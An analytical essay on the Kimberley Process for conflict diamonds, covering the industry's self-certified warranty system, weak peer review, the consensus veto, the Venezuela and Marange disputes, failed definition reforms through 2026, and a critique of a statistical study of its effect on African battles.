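The System of Warranties is the industry's attempt to cover diamond sales between border crossings. Under the original wording, sellers guaranteed that their diamonds were conflict-free on the basis of "personal knowledge and/or written guarantees" from their suppliers. The World Diamond Council's *System of Warranties* explains that each seller relies on the integrity of the previous warranty. If the first seller lies, ten later sellers can repeat the lie in good faith, and their signatures add no new evidence about where the stone came from.

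Independent audits could have made the chain more reliable, but the industry's promise of them weakened over time. According to Yager, the 2001 draft required independent auditors to inspect all the sales invoices of participating firms. In the 2002 text, governments only recorded their understanding that the industry's system would provide for "verification by independent auditors". Under the World Diamond Council's *System of Warranties Guidelines* (2018), firms have their own accountants compare the warranties received and issued, and bring in external auditors only "if applicable under national law".

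The guidelines add that trade bodies "cannot be held responsible for monitoring" each firm, although they can expel a firm that breaks the rules. The industry wrote these guidelines, so governments are to blame for the missing audits only for accepting a promise without making it binding.

The European Union tried to make it binding. Under its 2002 regulation, an approved trade body had to require its members to hire an independent auditor to certify their records. It also had to expel serious offenders and publicise their names, and the European Commission could remove it from the approved list. In return, officials could accept its members' signed declarations as proof of lawful import. The auditor still worked for the trader and checked invoices rather than stones, but firms had something to lose if the audits stopped.

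The World Diamond Council introduced a revised warranty system on 21 September 2021. It gave firms three years to adopt the new wording for purchases of rough diamonds and five years for everything else, and the transition ended on 21 September 2026. A firm must now register online, answer a yearly questionnaire about its practices and keep records of its warranties. It receives an identification number to show its business partners. IDEX Online's *New World Diamond Council Warranty Rules Take Effect* describes the change as the addition of a due-diligence process.

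The new guarantee goes beyond the Kimberley definition by also committing firms to standards on human rights, labour rights, corruption and money laundering. An official of the World Jewellery Confederation said the industry had hoped governments would add these subjects to the Kimberley Process but decided not to wait, according to Mining Weekly's *WDC’s revised system of warranties now requires self assessment*. Elodie Daguzan, executive director of the World Diamond Council, called the system "a cornerstone of trust" in the supply chain (Nkomfe, 2026, *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing*).

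The revision added more questions but no independent audits, so firms still certify themselves. The World Diamond Council's *Introduction to the System of Warranties* (2023) describes the revised system as a mechanism, not a standard, and says "therefore, it is not audited". A firm that completes the questionnaire receives its number without a visit from anyone. Yet the council's *How to implement the SoW* (2024) tells firms that this number "serves as proof of your company's compliance". The council keeps only the answers it needs to register the firm and choose its questions. The questionnaire may help an honest firm notice a problem, but it won't catch a firm that lies in its answers.

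Some firms accept a stricter regime. The Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry body, has an auditable code of practices, and firms that comply with it automatically meet the warranty system's minimum requirements. But demand for outside checks seems limited. SCS Global Services, an American certification company, offered independent verification of individual diamonds for seven years but closed the programme on 1 September 2026, three weeks before the warranty transition ended. IDEX Online's *SCS Abandons Diamond Sustainability Certification* reports that the company said the mining sector had never adopted the programme and there was no clear regulatory path for such claims.

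### Governments reviewing governments

The scheme began without a regular system for checking its members. Governments could send a review mission to a country if they had "credible indications of significant non-compliance", but that country had to consent to the visit and to the team's size, instructions and timetable. In October 2003, after pressure from campaigners, members added annual reports and voluntary review visits for every country, not just those suspected of breaking the rules. A normal team had three government officials, one industry representative and one campaigner.

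The United Arab Emirates was the first to volunteer for a review visit, in 2004, and by 2007 every member except Venezuela had invited a team. Some reviews were useful. The team that visited the United States in 2005 found that American importers rarely confirmed the arrival of shipments and that exports needed physical inspection. GAO auditors reached the same conclusions a year later.

Other reviews were poor. In 2008 a review team of nine visited Guinea, whose official diamond exports had risen by 600 per cent in two years. The team spent less than two hours outside the capital, and its report was still unfinished almost 11 months later. Ian Smillie, a campaigner who had helped to design the review system, called it "a disaster" in a speech that Bieri quotes. He acknowledged that some reviews were thorough but said governments often ignored the recommendations. IPIS and its co-authors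 report that reviews have since become less frequent and shallower.

Even a thorough review is not independent verification as defined earlier, because the government under review has a say in who the reviewers are and how long they stay. Under the founding text, reports on compliance go to a restricted part of the scheme's website, and everyone involved should "observe strict confidentiality", so a diamond buyer can't use the findings to decide which country's certificates to trust.

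The campaign groups Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada supplied some of the missing scrutiny by publishing their own investigations of Brazil, Venezuela, Zimbabwe and other members. Bieri judges that in several cases the scheme would probably not have acted without them. Governments could not control or suppress this work, but it depended on two organisations that had to fund it themselves and could not force anyone to show them records.

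### Who stood behind an American certificate

According to the GAO's 2006 report, most members have a government agency issue their certificates. The United States, which has no diamond mines, gave the job to a private body, the U.S. Kimberley Process Authority, made up of diamond industry representatives. The authority licensed 17 companies to issue certificates, including shipping firms and firms that traded rough diamonds themselves. The companies issued 1,970 certificates in 2005.

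GAO auditors found that nobody inspected the contents of export parcels, including customs officers, the authority and its licensees. A co-director of the authority said the licensee and the exporter were responsible for the information on a certificate, while a State Department official said the licensees were. Two shipping firms that issued about half of the certificates said they relied on the exporter's signed warranty, so an American certificate could rest entirely on the exporter's word.

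The State Department supervised the authority loosely. It had to review the authority's work every year and report to Congress, but it had no formal plan for doing so, and the GAO found its reports more descriptive than evaluative. The authority had visited five of its licensees, without a plan for choosing them. In 2005 one foreign country received 26 American certificates with mistakes covered by correction fluid, which made it hard to rule out tampering.

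American law left it to importers to confirm to the exporting country that a shipment of rough diamonds had arrived, and no agency tracked whether they did. Importers confirmed 2 per cent of Belgium's shipments to the United States in 2004 and 18 per cent in 2005, while Belgium's other trading partners confirmed 95 and 97 per cent in the same years. The American figure reached 35 per cent by June 2006, after the State Department had sent reminders to about 150 importers.

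The trade figures were also implausible at first. For 2003 the United States reported exporting almost 3 million carats more of rough diamonds than it imported, which a country that mines none cannot do for long. Officials traced some of this to errors, such as polished stones recorded as rough, and by 2005 the gap was below 300,000 carats. They did not know how much of the rest came from old stocks and how much, if any, from smuggling.

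This doesn't prove that conflict diamonds passed through the United States, because the GAO tested controls and did not trace stones. On two occasions, customs officers inspected every rough diamond import at New York's main airport and found that importers had mostly declared their goods correctly. The high confirmation rates elsewhere suggest that some members ran the scheme better. But the American government had more money for inspections than Sierra Leone or Liberia did, and it had not opened any export parcels to check them.

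## Why Global Witness left the Kimberley Process, and why reform has failed since

By the end of the 2000s, campaigners, auditors and the Kimberley Process's own review teams had reported most of these weaknesses. Members could have closed the gaps or punished the countries that exploited them, but only if every member government agreed.

### How one government can stop a decision

In August 2001 the negotiators considered an early draft of the scheme that would have let the plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, decide by majority vote if it could not reach consensus. Certain matters would have needed a larger majority. The negotiators never agreed on a voting procedure, as Smillie (2010) recounts in *Paddles for Kimberley*. The final text provides only for decisions by consensus and, where members can't reach it, for the chair to "conduct consultations".

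The Kimberley Process' *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003) define consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any participant present, so a government can block a decision only by attending and objecting. Firms and campaigners can speak and submit proposals as observers, but they can't block decisions.

A single objection can also block penalties and amendments. A country facing suspension can object to its own suspension, because the 2003 rules make no exception for the accused. Proposed amendments to the founding text must reach the chair 90 days before the plenary. Members can't easily abolish the veto either, because changing the rules of procedure also requires a plenary decision. Since 2007, Russia has chaired the committee that deals with those rules, according to the Kimberley Process' *Working Groups*.

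Consensus gets harder to reach as membership grows. In a hypothetical example, if each of 60 participants independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, it passes 55 per cent of the time. If each has a 5 per cent chance, it passes only about 5 per cent of the time, even though an average of 57 participants would not object. Governments tend to object in groups, which makes agreement more likely than in this example, but a proposal still has to be acceptable to the least willing member.

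Even so, members removed several countries in the early years. In 2003 a committee of seven governments, two campaign groups and the World Diamond Council examined every member's laws, and nine countries, including Brazil and Norway, lost their places. Officially the committee was only determining who met the entry requirements, and members spoke of dropping a country "from the list" rather than expelling it. The Canadian chair issued the notice removing the Republic of Congo after its president had let a review team survey the diamond fields from the air. It was much harder to act against a government that refused to cooperate or had allies among the members.

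### Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela

Of the three failures Global Witness named when it left, Côte d'Ivoire fell most clearly within the scheme's mandate, because rebels held the diamond-mining north of the country. Members had barred Ivorian stones from the legal trade, but smugglers took them out through neighbouring countries. Smillie writes that reviewers spent a year on a report about Ghana and missed the Ivorian conflict diamonds passing through the country. A tougher United Nations report then revealed them.

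The main obstacle to stopping Ivorian diamonds seems to have been detection, not a veto. The diamonds were already illegal, but a typical review lasted only about three days, and a majority vote in the plenary would not have helped customs officers in Ghana recognise them.

Venezuela openly defied the scheme. In mid-2005 it stopped issuing certificates and broke off communication, while its miners kept working and traders exported the stones with little concealment. Partnership Africa Canada documented this in 2006, but a review team did not visit until October 2008, after bitter arguments among the members and widespread calls for Venezuela's expulsion. The Venezuelan government arranged the whole visit, excluded campaigners from the team and kept the reviewers away from mines and trading areas. The reviewers still confirmed many of the campaigners' findings.

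A month later Venezuela announced that it would "self-suspend" and halt all diamond production and trade for at least two years. The other members accepted this, and in March 2009 the chair, Namibia, praised the arrangement as an example of "mutual inclusiveness". By then five diamond-mining cooperatives had obtained new leases through a state-owned company, and the smuggling continued.

The suspension had very little effect on Venezuela, which had already stopped using certificates. Expulsion would have shown other governments that they could not abandon the rules and remain members, though it would not have stopped smugglers who did without certificates either. In 2013 members were still asking Venezuela to host a review mission before it could participate fully again, according to a Kimberley Process communiqué. Venezuela was the most obvious source of resistance, but governments that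 preferred a face-saving arrangement to a confrontation made it easy for Venezuela to resist.

Vetoes also affected what the scheme said publicly. Each year the chair drafts a UN General Assembly resolution on the Kimberley Process. In 2009 Venezuela and Zimbabwe each insisted that the draft not mention them, and China insisted that it not mention human rights. The General Assembly adopted a text that mentioned none of these subjects, though they had taken up most of the scheme's time for two years.

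### Marange

In 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields, in the east of the country, from small-scale diggers and killed about 200 people. Human Rights Watch (2011) also reported beatings and forced labour by soldiers and police. Under the scheme's definition the stones were not conflict diamonds, because the killers worked for the government. But smuggling broke the rules whoever did it. Police in Dubai and India had made arrests over large volumes of Zimbabwean stones, and foreign dealers ran buying offices just across the border in Mozambique.

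Members argued for months before a review team visited Zimbabwe from 30 June to 4 July 2009. Marange diamond exports had been suspended that June. In November Zimbabwe agreed to a Joint Work Plan, under which it would withdraw the army, act against smuggling and legalise small-scale mining. According to Global Witness, the scheme would authorise further exports on the basis of these reforms. The members also appointed a monitor, but his terms of reference left out almost all the subjects in dispute. Smillie says Zimbabwe escaped censure because South Africa and other neighbours strongly supported it.

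Some people in the trade were angry too. Martin Rapaport, a leading industry figure who had helped design the Kimberley Process, wrote to the World Diamond Council in December 2009. The council had taken part in the review mission and knew its findings. Rapaport accused it of using the scheme's confidentiality rule to cover up severe abuses, and of failing to warn traders that Marange stones with valid certificates had reached the cutting centres.

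Once exports needed the scheme's approval, Zimbabwe's critics, such as the United States, could veto a return to normal trade, just as its allies could veto a penalty. According to Global Witness, a plenary in Jerusalem in November 2010 left the dispute unresolved.

In March 2011 the new chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, tried to end the deadlock on his own by allowing Zimbabwe to export Marange diamonds immediately. The United States threatened to act against buyers because it had sanctions on a state mining company that was a major partner in the mines (Rukuni 2011, *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist*).

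Yamba tried again at a meeting in Kinshasa that June. He sent members a notice stating that the plenary "endorses exports" from two operations, Marange Resources and Mbada, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Yamba Statement Approves Zimbabwe's Rough Export*. The trade magazine JCK reported that the US State Department replied that his text "did not attract consensus" and that exports should not proceed until a text did. The rules of procedure place the chair under the plenary's authority, so Yamba had no obvious power to decide the matter. But only the plenary, where Zimbabwe could object, could overrule him.

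The governments reached an agreement on 1 November 2011, again in Kinshasa. It allowed Marange Resources and Mbada to export immediately, and other operations to export once a monitoring team had checked them. By mid-January 2012 the team had cleared a third company, according to the Kimberley Process' *Compliance Verification of Diamond Mining Corporation* (2012). The World Diamond Council (2011) called the agreement "a real milestone", but Alfred Brownell, a Liberian campaigner, said the scheme had "effectively given up on Zimbabwe".

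The pressure on Zimbabwe may have had some effect before it ended. *Monitoring Marange*, Simpson's doctoral thesis at Oxford, agrees that attempts to write human rights into the scheme's rules failed and that corrupt networks gained access to the legal trade. But it argues that years of monitoring and publicity restrained the Zimbabwean state in and around the diamond fields. It also lists an American-led push for regime change among the pressures on Zimbabwe, which may help explain why neighbouring governments treated a dispute over killings and smuggling as a political attack.

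### The campaigners leave

Smillie had already left in 2009. He later wrote that he "could no longer tolerate the hypocrisy and inaction" on the scheme's most glaring problems. Most other campaigners stayed for another two years in the Civil Society Coalition, the group of non-governmental organisations that attend the scheme's meetings as observers.

The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition announced a vote of no confidence and walked out at the Kinshasa meeting in June 2011. In its statement (2011), the coalition said the scheme could not hold rule-breakers to account or assure shoppers that their diamonds were clean. It also complained that other members had said nothing while Zimbabwe's minister treated them with contempt at three meetings in a row. In *Global Witness Founding Director’s statement on NGO Coalition walk-out*, Gooch (2011) blamed both governments and the diamond industry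 for refusing to take a stand. She gave the governments "a very narrow window" to change course.

In October the coalition said it would boycott the November plenary. Yamba replied that he would "continue to work with those who wish so", according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Politics, Principles and Practice* (2011). The campaigners were therefore absent when governments approved the Marange exports, though as observers they could not have blocked the decision. Global Witness gave up its observer seat on 5 December. Partnership Africa Canada, by then called IMPACT, left in December 2017. The coalition has remained and still speaks at every plenary.

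### Gooch's argument and the industry's reply

Gooch explained the decision in a longer message, which the campaigning website Mines and Communities reprinted. She accepted that the scheme had done "much that is useful". Her main complaint about governments was that they would not hold one another to account. She thought the approval of Marange exports was worse than inaction, because the scheme was now certifying diamonds from the site of mass killings.

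She accused the firms of avoiding regulation when the scheme began by "undertaking to deliver a meaningful supply chain control scheme". Nine years later, she wrote, their System of Warranties still had no independent verification. She concluded that voluntary schemes could not work while companies and countries competed for minerals, so Global Witness wanted the law to require audits.

The industry weakened its promise of independent auditors, which supports much of this charge. But governments might not have regulated the trade even if the industry had promised nothing. The industry's offer probably made it easier for them to leave domestic sales unregulated, but some were looking for a reason to do so. Gooch's word "voluntary" also fits the warranties better than the certificates, which national laws make compulsory.

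The World Diamond Council said it regretted Global Witness's departure. It conceded that the scheme was sometimes slow, but pointed out that members had suspended Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela, and that the Kinshasa agreement covered only Marange operations that had shown they complied. Its president, Eli Izhakoff, said that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged".

The reply about Marange is correct under the scheme's rules. A mine can meet the requirements for records, seals and security even if soldiers killed the previous diggers. Global Witness objected to the scheme allowing this. The reply about Venezuela is weaker, because the country had suspended itself and its diamonds were still reaching the world market.

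Izhakoff had a better point about engagement, since campaigners who leave the Kimberley Process lose their places on review teams and the confidential reports that come with them. But they can still publish their own investigations.

Bone defends the scheme more fully in *The Kimberley Process*, which sets out the industry's view. Bone argues that attacking the Kimberley Process as if it had its own police and inspectors is pointless, because it depends on member governments for political will, border control and customs. This is a fair description of the certificates, but not of the warranties, which the firms run themselves.

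### Eight demands

Smillie responded two days after Global Witness left. He called its criticism 99 per cent accurate and disagreed with one word. Global Witness had called the scheme "outdated", whereas Smillie thought the problem it addressed was as serious as ever and the scheme was simply ineffective. He believed that members could still repair it, and he set out the coalition's demands:

- make respect for human rights part of the scheme's standards;
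- add independent monitoring to the reviews that governments carry out on one another;
- bring cutting and polishing firms under the rules;
- end decision-making by consensus;
- publish all monitoring reports, annual reports and statistics;
- set standard penalties that rise with the offence, and offer technical help to countries that struggle to comply;
- pay more attention to development in places where people dig for diamonds by hand;
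- create a small professional secretariat.

In his 2010 paper, Smillie suggested replacing the consensus rule. Members would still try to reach consensus, but if they failed, a simple majority of those voting would decide. Suspensions and changes of membership would need 75 per cent. He also called for an independent evaluation of the industry's warranties.

According to Smillie, the veto had blocked almost every reform proposal for seven years, but most of the demands had also received "little or only lukewarm support from industry". He described the World Diamond Council as too quick to compromise and to promise that things were improving. Firms could have supported reforms publicly without having a vote, and governments that depend on diamond revenue might have listened to them.

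The coalition also considered setting up a parallel body that willing governments and firms could join, with a stricter certificate. This would have resembled the "sequential construction" that Downs and colleagues recommend, in which the keenest members start first.

Of the proposed reforms, firms and governments found a secretariat the easiest to accept. The World Diamond Council said it was "particularly pleased" when the 2011 plenary endorsed professional administrative support, according to The Retail Jeweler (2011). The scheme now has a permanent secretariat, and Botswana provides its offices. A secretariat can keep records and remind governments of deadlines, but having one gives nobody the power to punish them.

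### Attempts to widen the definition, 2012 to 2024

The members soon began a review of the scheme. In June 2013 South Africa's minerals minister, Susan Shabangu, told a meeting that her government, which held the chair that year, fully supported the proposed reforms. SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013) reports that she also said 99 per cent of traded diamonds were now conflict-free. That figure relied on the narrow definition of conflict diamonds, which the review left unchanged.

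A second attempt ran from 2017 to 2019. According to the World Diamond Council's *A work in progress*, the definition of conflict diamonds was first on a special committee's list of subjects to settle. The council itself now wanted a broader definition. Its president at the time, Stephane Fischler, said agreement was tantalisingly close, but governments could not reach consensus at the November 2019 plenary in New Delhi, as the trade publication Rapaport reported.

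In 2021 the members adopted a declaration on responsible diamond sourcing, which acknowledged many of the problems campaigners had raised. The declaration was evidently easier to pass than an amendment. Four years later, the coalition said the declaration had changed nothing in how the scheme works.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made agreement much less likely. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the scheme, and Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds. At the 2024 plenary in Dubai, Russia "again abused the rules around consensus" to prevent a discussion of the war's effects on the diamond trade, according to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024). The plenary must adopt its agenda by consensus at the start of each meeting, so a single member can keep a subject from being discussed.

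The Kimberley Process announced that the same plenary had readmitted the Central African Republic after a ban of about ten years. Members had therefore been able to agree on a penalty and keep it in force. But the coalition later argued that the embargo had encouraged smuggling and violence because members had not backed it with strong measures on the ground.

### Dubai, November 2025

The next attempt came closest to success, at least by the industry's account. The World Diamond Council led three years of drafting, according to Gems2Jewellery's *WDC Urges KP to Support Historic Reform* (2025). In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, a group of producing countries, proposed a wording that the council said had broad support. Some participants announced a breakthrough. Gems2Jewellery's *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”* reports that the coalition did not consider it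 one, because the two sides still disagreed widely on the main question.

The new definition would have added militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and "other non-state actors". It would have covered armed conflict and systematic or widespread violence, and named mining communities as people the scheme should protect. It did not cover armies or police forces. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) lists the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine as participants that rejected it for this reason.

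*Kimberley Process* (2025), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), argues that diamonds linked to armed conflict or widespread violence by state actors "must also be labelled 'conflict diamonds'", and that members should have been able to discuss how Russian diamonds pay for the war in Ukraine. Jaff Bamenjo, who then led the coalition, also opposed the narrower text because he thought condemning violence by some groups but not by governments would lower the scheme's standards.

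The African producers answered that a clause on state actors would threaten their sovereignty and turn a trade scheme into a political forum. But falling diamond revenues also gave them a reason to want a deal. Their association's director, Ellah Muchemwa, said consumers needed confidence in the scheme. Its definition still covered only rebel movements, which had become much rarer. IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) adds that the producers accused Western governments of bypassing the scheme by imposing their own sanctions on Russia.

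Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, supported the producers' text. She said treaties never use the term "state actors" and that the scheme should adopt the UN's phrase "non-state armed groups". The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, said in *Closing Remarks by KP Chair* (2025) that 30 participants supported the change and that only four at the ministers' meeting refused to change their position. He accused countries that had grown rich on African diamonds of denying Africa a victory because of a quarrel that had nothing to do with Africa.

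Some of the opposition probably came from the war. JCK notes that reform-minded governments such as the EU's would probably have backed the same text a few years earlier, and that many participants thought the EU had insisted on including state actors to target Russia. Hans Merket, an IPIS researcher and coalition member, said the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free. He regarded the attempt as "a lost cause" from the start. But a political motive does not make the opponents wrong about the text, which would not have covered the killings at Marange.

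In the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), Bamenjo said that "vetoes came from all sides". Western governments blocked the version without state actors, while African governments, Russia and its allies would not accept one that included them. The count of 30 against a handful is accurate for the proposed text, but it leaves out this second group of vetoes.

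Bamenjo also doubted that a new definition would achieve much. Members would still have to agree that particular diamonds met it, and any such decision "would simply be vetoed". Even if they did agree, they had no good plan for what to do next. He complained that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit and that others sent in no annual reports.

Participants at the meeting could not agree on a chair for 2026. Israel had already blocked Qatar from the post, and South Africa objected to the United Arab Emirates serving another year because the position is supposed to rotate. The United States did not attend. The participants also failed to agree on a closing communiqué, so the factions issued press releases blaming each other.

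### New Delhi, December 2026

India eventually took the chair and held the next plenary in New Delhi. At the opening session, Ronnie VanderLinden, who had succeeded Zerouki at the World Diamond Council, asked members to decide on the definition immediately. He said they did not need "three more years of back and forth", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*.

They did not reach a decision. On 4 December VanderLinden confirmed that the definition was still open and said the council would ask Ghana, the chair for 2027, to take it up. He did not name the governments that blocked agreement. IDEX Online reported that the coalition's closing assessment said participants could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds and Russia's war.

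The plenary adopted four decisions, all administrative, on the secretariat's funding for 2027 to 2029, its 2027 budget, what to do when there is no vice-chair, and Armenia's selection as the next vice-chair. IANS also reports that the monitoring group had finalised six review reports. At six a year, a scheme with 60 participants would take ten years to review everyone once. In 2010 Smillie put the usual interval between reviews at about three years.

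### Firms, governments or the voting rule

Under Smillie's proposed voting rule, the wider definition would have passed in Dubai with 83 per cent if governments had split 30 to 6 and the rest had abstained. Members could also have tried to expel Venezuela in 2006 or 2007 without waiting for it to suspend itself. The consensus rule therefore does a good deal of harm, because it lets a few governments block what most of the others would accept.

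But majority voting would have favoured the text that left out state actors, because far fewer governments in Dubai supported the stricter version, which included armies and police. A scheme run by majority would probably have a wider definition of conflict diamonds today and would still treat Marange's diamonds as clean.

Outvoted governments could also leave. The ban on trade with outsiders works because nearly every producer and trading centre belongs to the scheme. If Russia left after losing a vote, the scheme would lose a third of the world's production, and if the EU left, it would lose Antwerp. Members would then have to choose between cutting off a large part of the trade and relaxing the ban. The veto has helped avoid that choice, but only by keeping the rules mild enough for every member to accept.

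Governments bear most of the blame for the failures to penalize violators and to revise the definition of conflict diamonds. They protected Zimbabwe, let Venezuela choose its own punishment, and have vetoed one another's proposed definitions since 2019. A different voting rule would have given them less power to do this, but many would still have wanted the same outcomes.

The firms welcomed the Marange agreement in 2011 and did little to support the campaigners' demands, but by 2019 they were asking for a wider definition of conflict diamonds. They still favour a definition that spares the governments of the countries where they buy their stones. This is some evidence that the scheme suits the industry, but weak evidence that the industry captured it, because firms have no veto and have failed to get even the change they asked for.

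The World Diamond Council could require independent verification of its warranties at any time without asking any government, but it didn't do so when it revised the warranty system in 2021.

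## Whether the Kimberley Process reduced war

Global Witness judged the Kimberley Process by how it handled three countries. The scheme's original purpose was to deprive rebels of money for war, so it also matters whether fighting declined where rebels could mine diamonds. *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024) found that fighting in those areas fell by about half. This is the best statistical evidence in the scheme's favour, but it is hard to interpret because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended just as the scheme began.

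### Comparing diamond rivers with the rest of Africa

Anyone with a shovel and a sieve can dig for river diamonds, which makes them more useful to rebels than diamonds from deep mines that need heavy machinery. Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore (2005), in *A Diamond Curse?*, found a strong link between diamonds, especially river diamonds, and the outbreak of civil war. The results were more mixed when they added diamonds to standard models of what causes civil wars.

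Binzel and colleagues divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across. After dropping slivers of coast and squares with missing data, they had 10,128 left, of which they classed 689 as likely to hold river diamonds. They identified these from a geological map that marks nearby rivers for up to 600 kilometres downstream of rocks likely to carry diamonds. They chose this over a map of actual diggings because war affects where people dig and records of small-scale mining are poor. Some of the 689 squares probably have no diamond digging, so the true effect on mining areas may be larger than the estimate.

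For each year from 1997 to 2013, they recorded whether each cell had at least one battle, meaning a clash between two organised armed groups. In an average year between 1997 and 2000, 8.6 per cent of diamond cells (about 59) had a battle, compared with 3.6 per cent of other cells. Between 2002 and 2005, the figures were 3.8 per cent (about 26) and 3.1 per cent. The share fell by 4.8 percentage points in diamond cells and by 0.5 points elsewhere. If diamond cells would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest of Africa, something specific to them explains the other 4.3 points.

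This method is called difference-in-differences. The study's main equation does the same calculation for several periods at once:

*Yᵢₜ = α + Σₖ βₖ(Dᵢ × Pₖₜ) + φₜ + δᵢ + εᵢₜ*

- *Yᵢₜ* is 1 if cell *i* had a battle in year *t*, and 0 if it did not.
- *Dᵢ* is 1 for a diamond cell and 0 for any other.
- *Pₖₜ* is 1 if year *t* falls in period *k*. The four periods are 1997–2000, 2002–2005, 2006–2009 and 2010–2013. The year 2001 belongs to none of them, because it is the baseline.
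- *φₜ* captures whatever made a year more or less violent across the whole continent.
- *δᵢ* captures whatever makes a cell permanently more or less violent, such as its terrain.
- *α* is a constant, and *εᵢₜ* is everything the other terms leave out.

The coefficient *βₖ* measures how much the gap between diamond cells and other cells in period *k* differed from the gap in 2001. For 2002–2005 it is −5.5 percentage points.

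Binzel and colleagues compare this 5.5-point fall with the earlier rate of 8.6 per cent and conclude that the scheme more than halved the frequency of fighting. But the fall is measured from 2001, when the gap was about a point wider than usual, while the 8.6 per cent is an average for 1997–2000. Measured from 1997–2000 instead, the fall is 4.4 points, still about half the earlier rate.

The estimates for the next two periods are larger, at 6.5 and 7.2 points. The last increase reflects a faster rise in violence outside diamond areas. Between 2006–2009 and 2010–2013, the share of cells with a battle rose from 2.9 to 4.1 per cent in diamond areas and from 3.3 to 5.1 per cent elsewhere. The study's claim of a permanent reduction therefore assumes that violence in diamond areas would otherwise have risen as much as it did elsewhere.

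### The study's checks

The main estimates do not show that diamond areas were already calming down before 2002, which would have meant the scheme deserved less credit. None of the years from 1997 to 2000 differs reliably from 2001, though four years is a short record. Binzel and colleagues then repeated the analysis in several ways. The table gives their estimates in percentage points relative to 2001, and the last column subtracts the first period from the second.

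| Version | 1997–2000 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2009 | 2010–2013 | Change from first to second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −1.1 | −5.5 | −6.5 | −7.2 | −4.4 |
| Without Angola and Sierra Leone | −1.8 | −2.8 | −4.0 | −4.5 | −1.0 |
| Without cells suited to deep mines | −0.6 | −4.4 | −5.4 | −6.0 | −3.8 |
| Allowing for weather and geography | −1.7 | −4.9 | −5.6 | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| Also allowing for each country's changes each year | −1.8 | −4.5 | −3.7 | −2.9 | −2.7 |
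| Using a second database of conflicts | −1.7 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −7.0 | −3.4 |

Other reforms aimed at large mining companies, including tougher American enforcement against bribery abroad, began at about the same time as the Kimberley Process. Those reforms could have affected the results in cells suited to deep mines, but removing these cells made little difference. The second database, which counts only conflicts that killed at least 25 people in a year, gives similar results.

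Binzel and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Small-scale miners dig for gold in much the same way as for diamonds, but gold needs no Kimberley certificate. If a general change in small-scale mining had reduced the fighting, battles should also have declined in gold areas. Of the 4,405 cells suited to river gold, 485 were also diamond cells. In the main version of this test, the estimates for gold never exceeded 0.6 points in either direction. The decline seems specific to diamond areas, but it could still be due to the end of wars that happened to be fought there.

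### The end of two wars

Angola's war ended soon after government troops killed Jonas Savimbi, the leader of the UNITA rebels, in February 2002. Sierra Leone's war ended the same year. Both countries have many river diamonds. When a war ends, battles decline most where they were most common, so peace in these two countries alone would have produced a large estimate of the Kimberley Process's effect.

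Without Angola and Sierra Leone, the estimated gap in 2002–2005 is 2.8 points below its 2001 level. Binzel and colleagues conclude that about half of the effect came from the two countries. But 2001 was an unusually bad year in the remaining diamond cells too. The gap in 1997–2000 was 1.8 points below its 2001 level, so the fall from that earlier average is only 1 point, less than a quarter of the 4.4 points in the main version. In 1997 and 1998 the gap was 2.4 points below its 2001 level, slightly lower than in 2003, the scheme's first official year.

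Outside the two countries, the evidence that the Kimberley Process reduced war is stronger for later years. In 2006–2009 the gap was 2.2 points below the earlier average, and in 2010–2013 it was 2.7 points below. The fall after 2001 is also clearer when conflict is measured by the number of deaths instead of whether a battle occurred, though the statistical support for it is weak in the first two periods.

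A tougher test allows for each country's changes from year to year by comparing diamond cells only with other cells in the same country, so a nationwide peace that reduced fighting equally everywhere would not affect the result. The estimates remain sizeable but shrink from 2.7 points below the earlier average in 2002–2005 to 1.1 points in 2010–2013, which makes a permanent effect less certain. This test can't fully separate the effect of the scheme from that of a war ending either. If Angola's armies had fought mainly over the diamond fields, peace would have reduced battles more there than in the rest of Angola, with or without certificates.

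Timing is a related problem, because the study treats 2002 as the scheme's first year, although it formally began in January 2003. Binzel and colleagues justify this with an American government report on a March 2002 meeting, which asked countries that could issue certificates to do so immediately and encouraged the others to start by June. In the main version, the estimate for 2002 is already 4.2 points. That would be a very fast effect for a scheme that many governments were still setting up, and Savimbi died before the March meeting.

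Supporters could reply that the campaign and the negotiations had an effect before any certificates existed. In *The Kimberley Process Has Failed at Its One Job*, Brooks-Rubin, a former special adviser on conflict diamonds at the US State Department, writes that the negotiations "surely had an impact" on diamonds from the wars of the time, but that the scheme has never effectively stopped the flow since 2003. If he is right about the early years, much of the credit belongs to public pressure on the trade rather than to the certificates.

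The yearly estimates that exclude Angola and Sierra Leone fit the scheme's timetable better. They grow from 1.6 points in 2002 to 2.2, 3.4 and 4.1 in 2005, and only the last two are statistically reliable. A new system of border controls might well take effect gradually like this. But Liberia's civil war and the main war in the Democratic Republic of Congo also ended in 2003, and the study does not report results without those countries. The end of the wars probably explains most of the sudden fall in fighting. The scheme may have contributed to the slower decline that followed.

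### Two earlier studies

Binzel and colleagues describe the evidence from two earlier attempts to measure the scheme's effect as only suggestive. *This Mine Is Mine!* (Berman and colleagues, 2017) found no substantial effect. However, it studied how changes in mineral prices affected fighting around industrial mines, whereas the scheme was a response to rebels who controlled river diamonds. Diamond prices are also hard to use this way because stones vary so much in type and quality. The result is therefore weak evidence against an effect on fighting over river diamonds.

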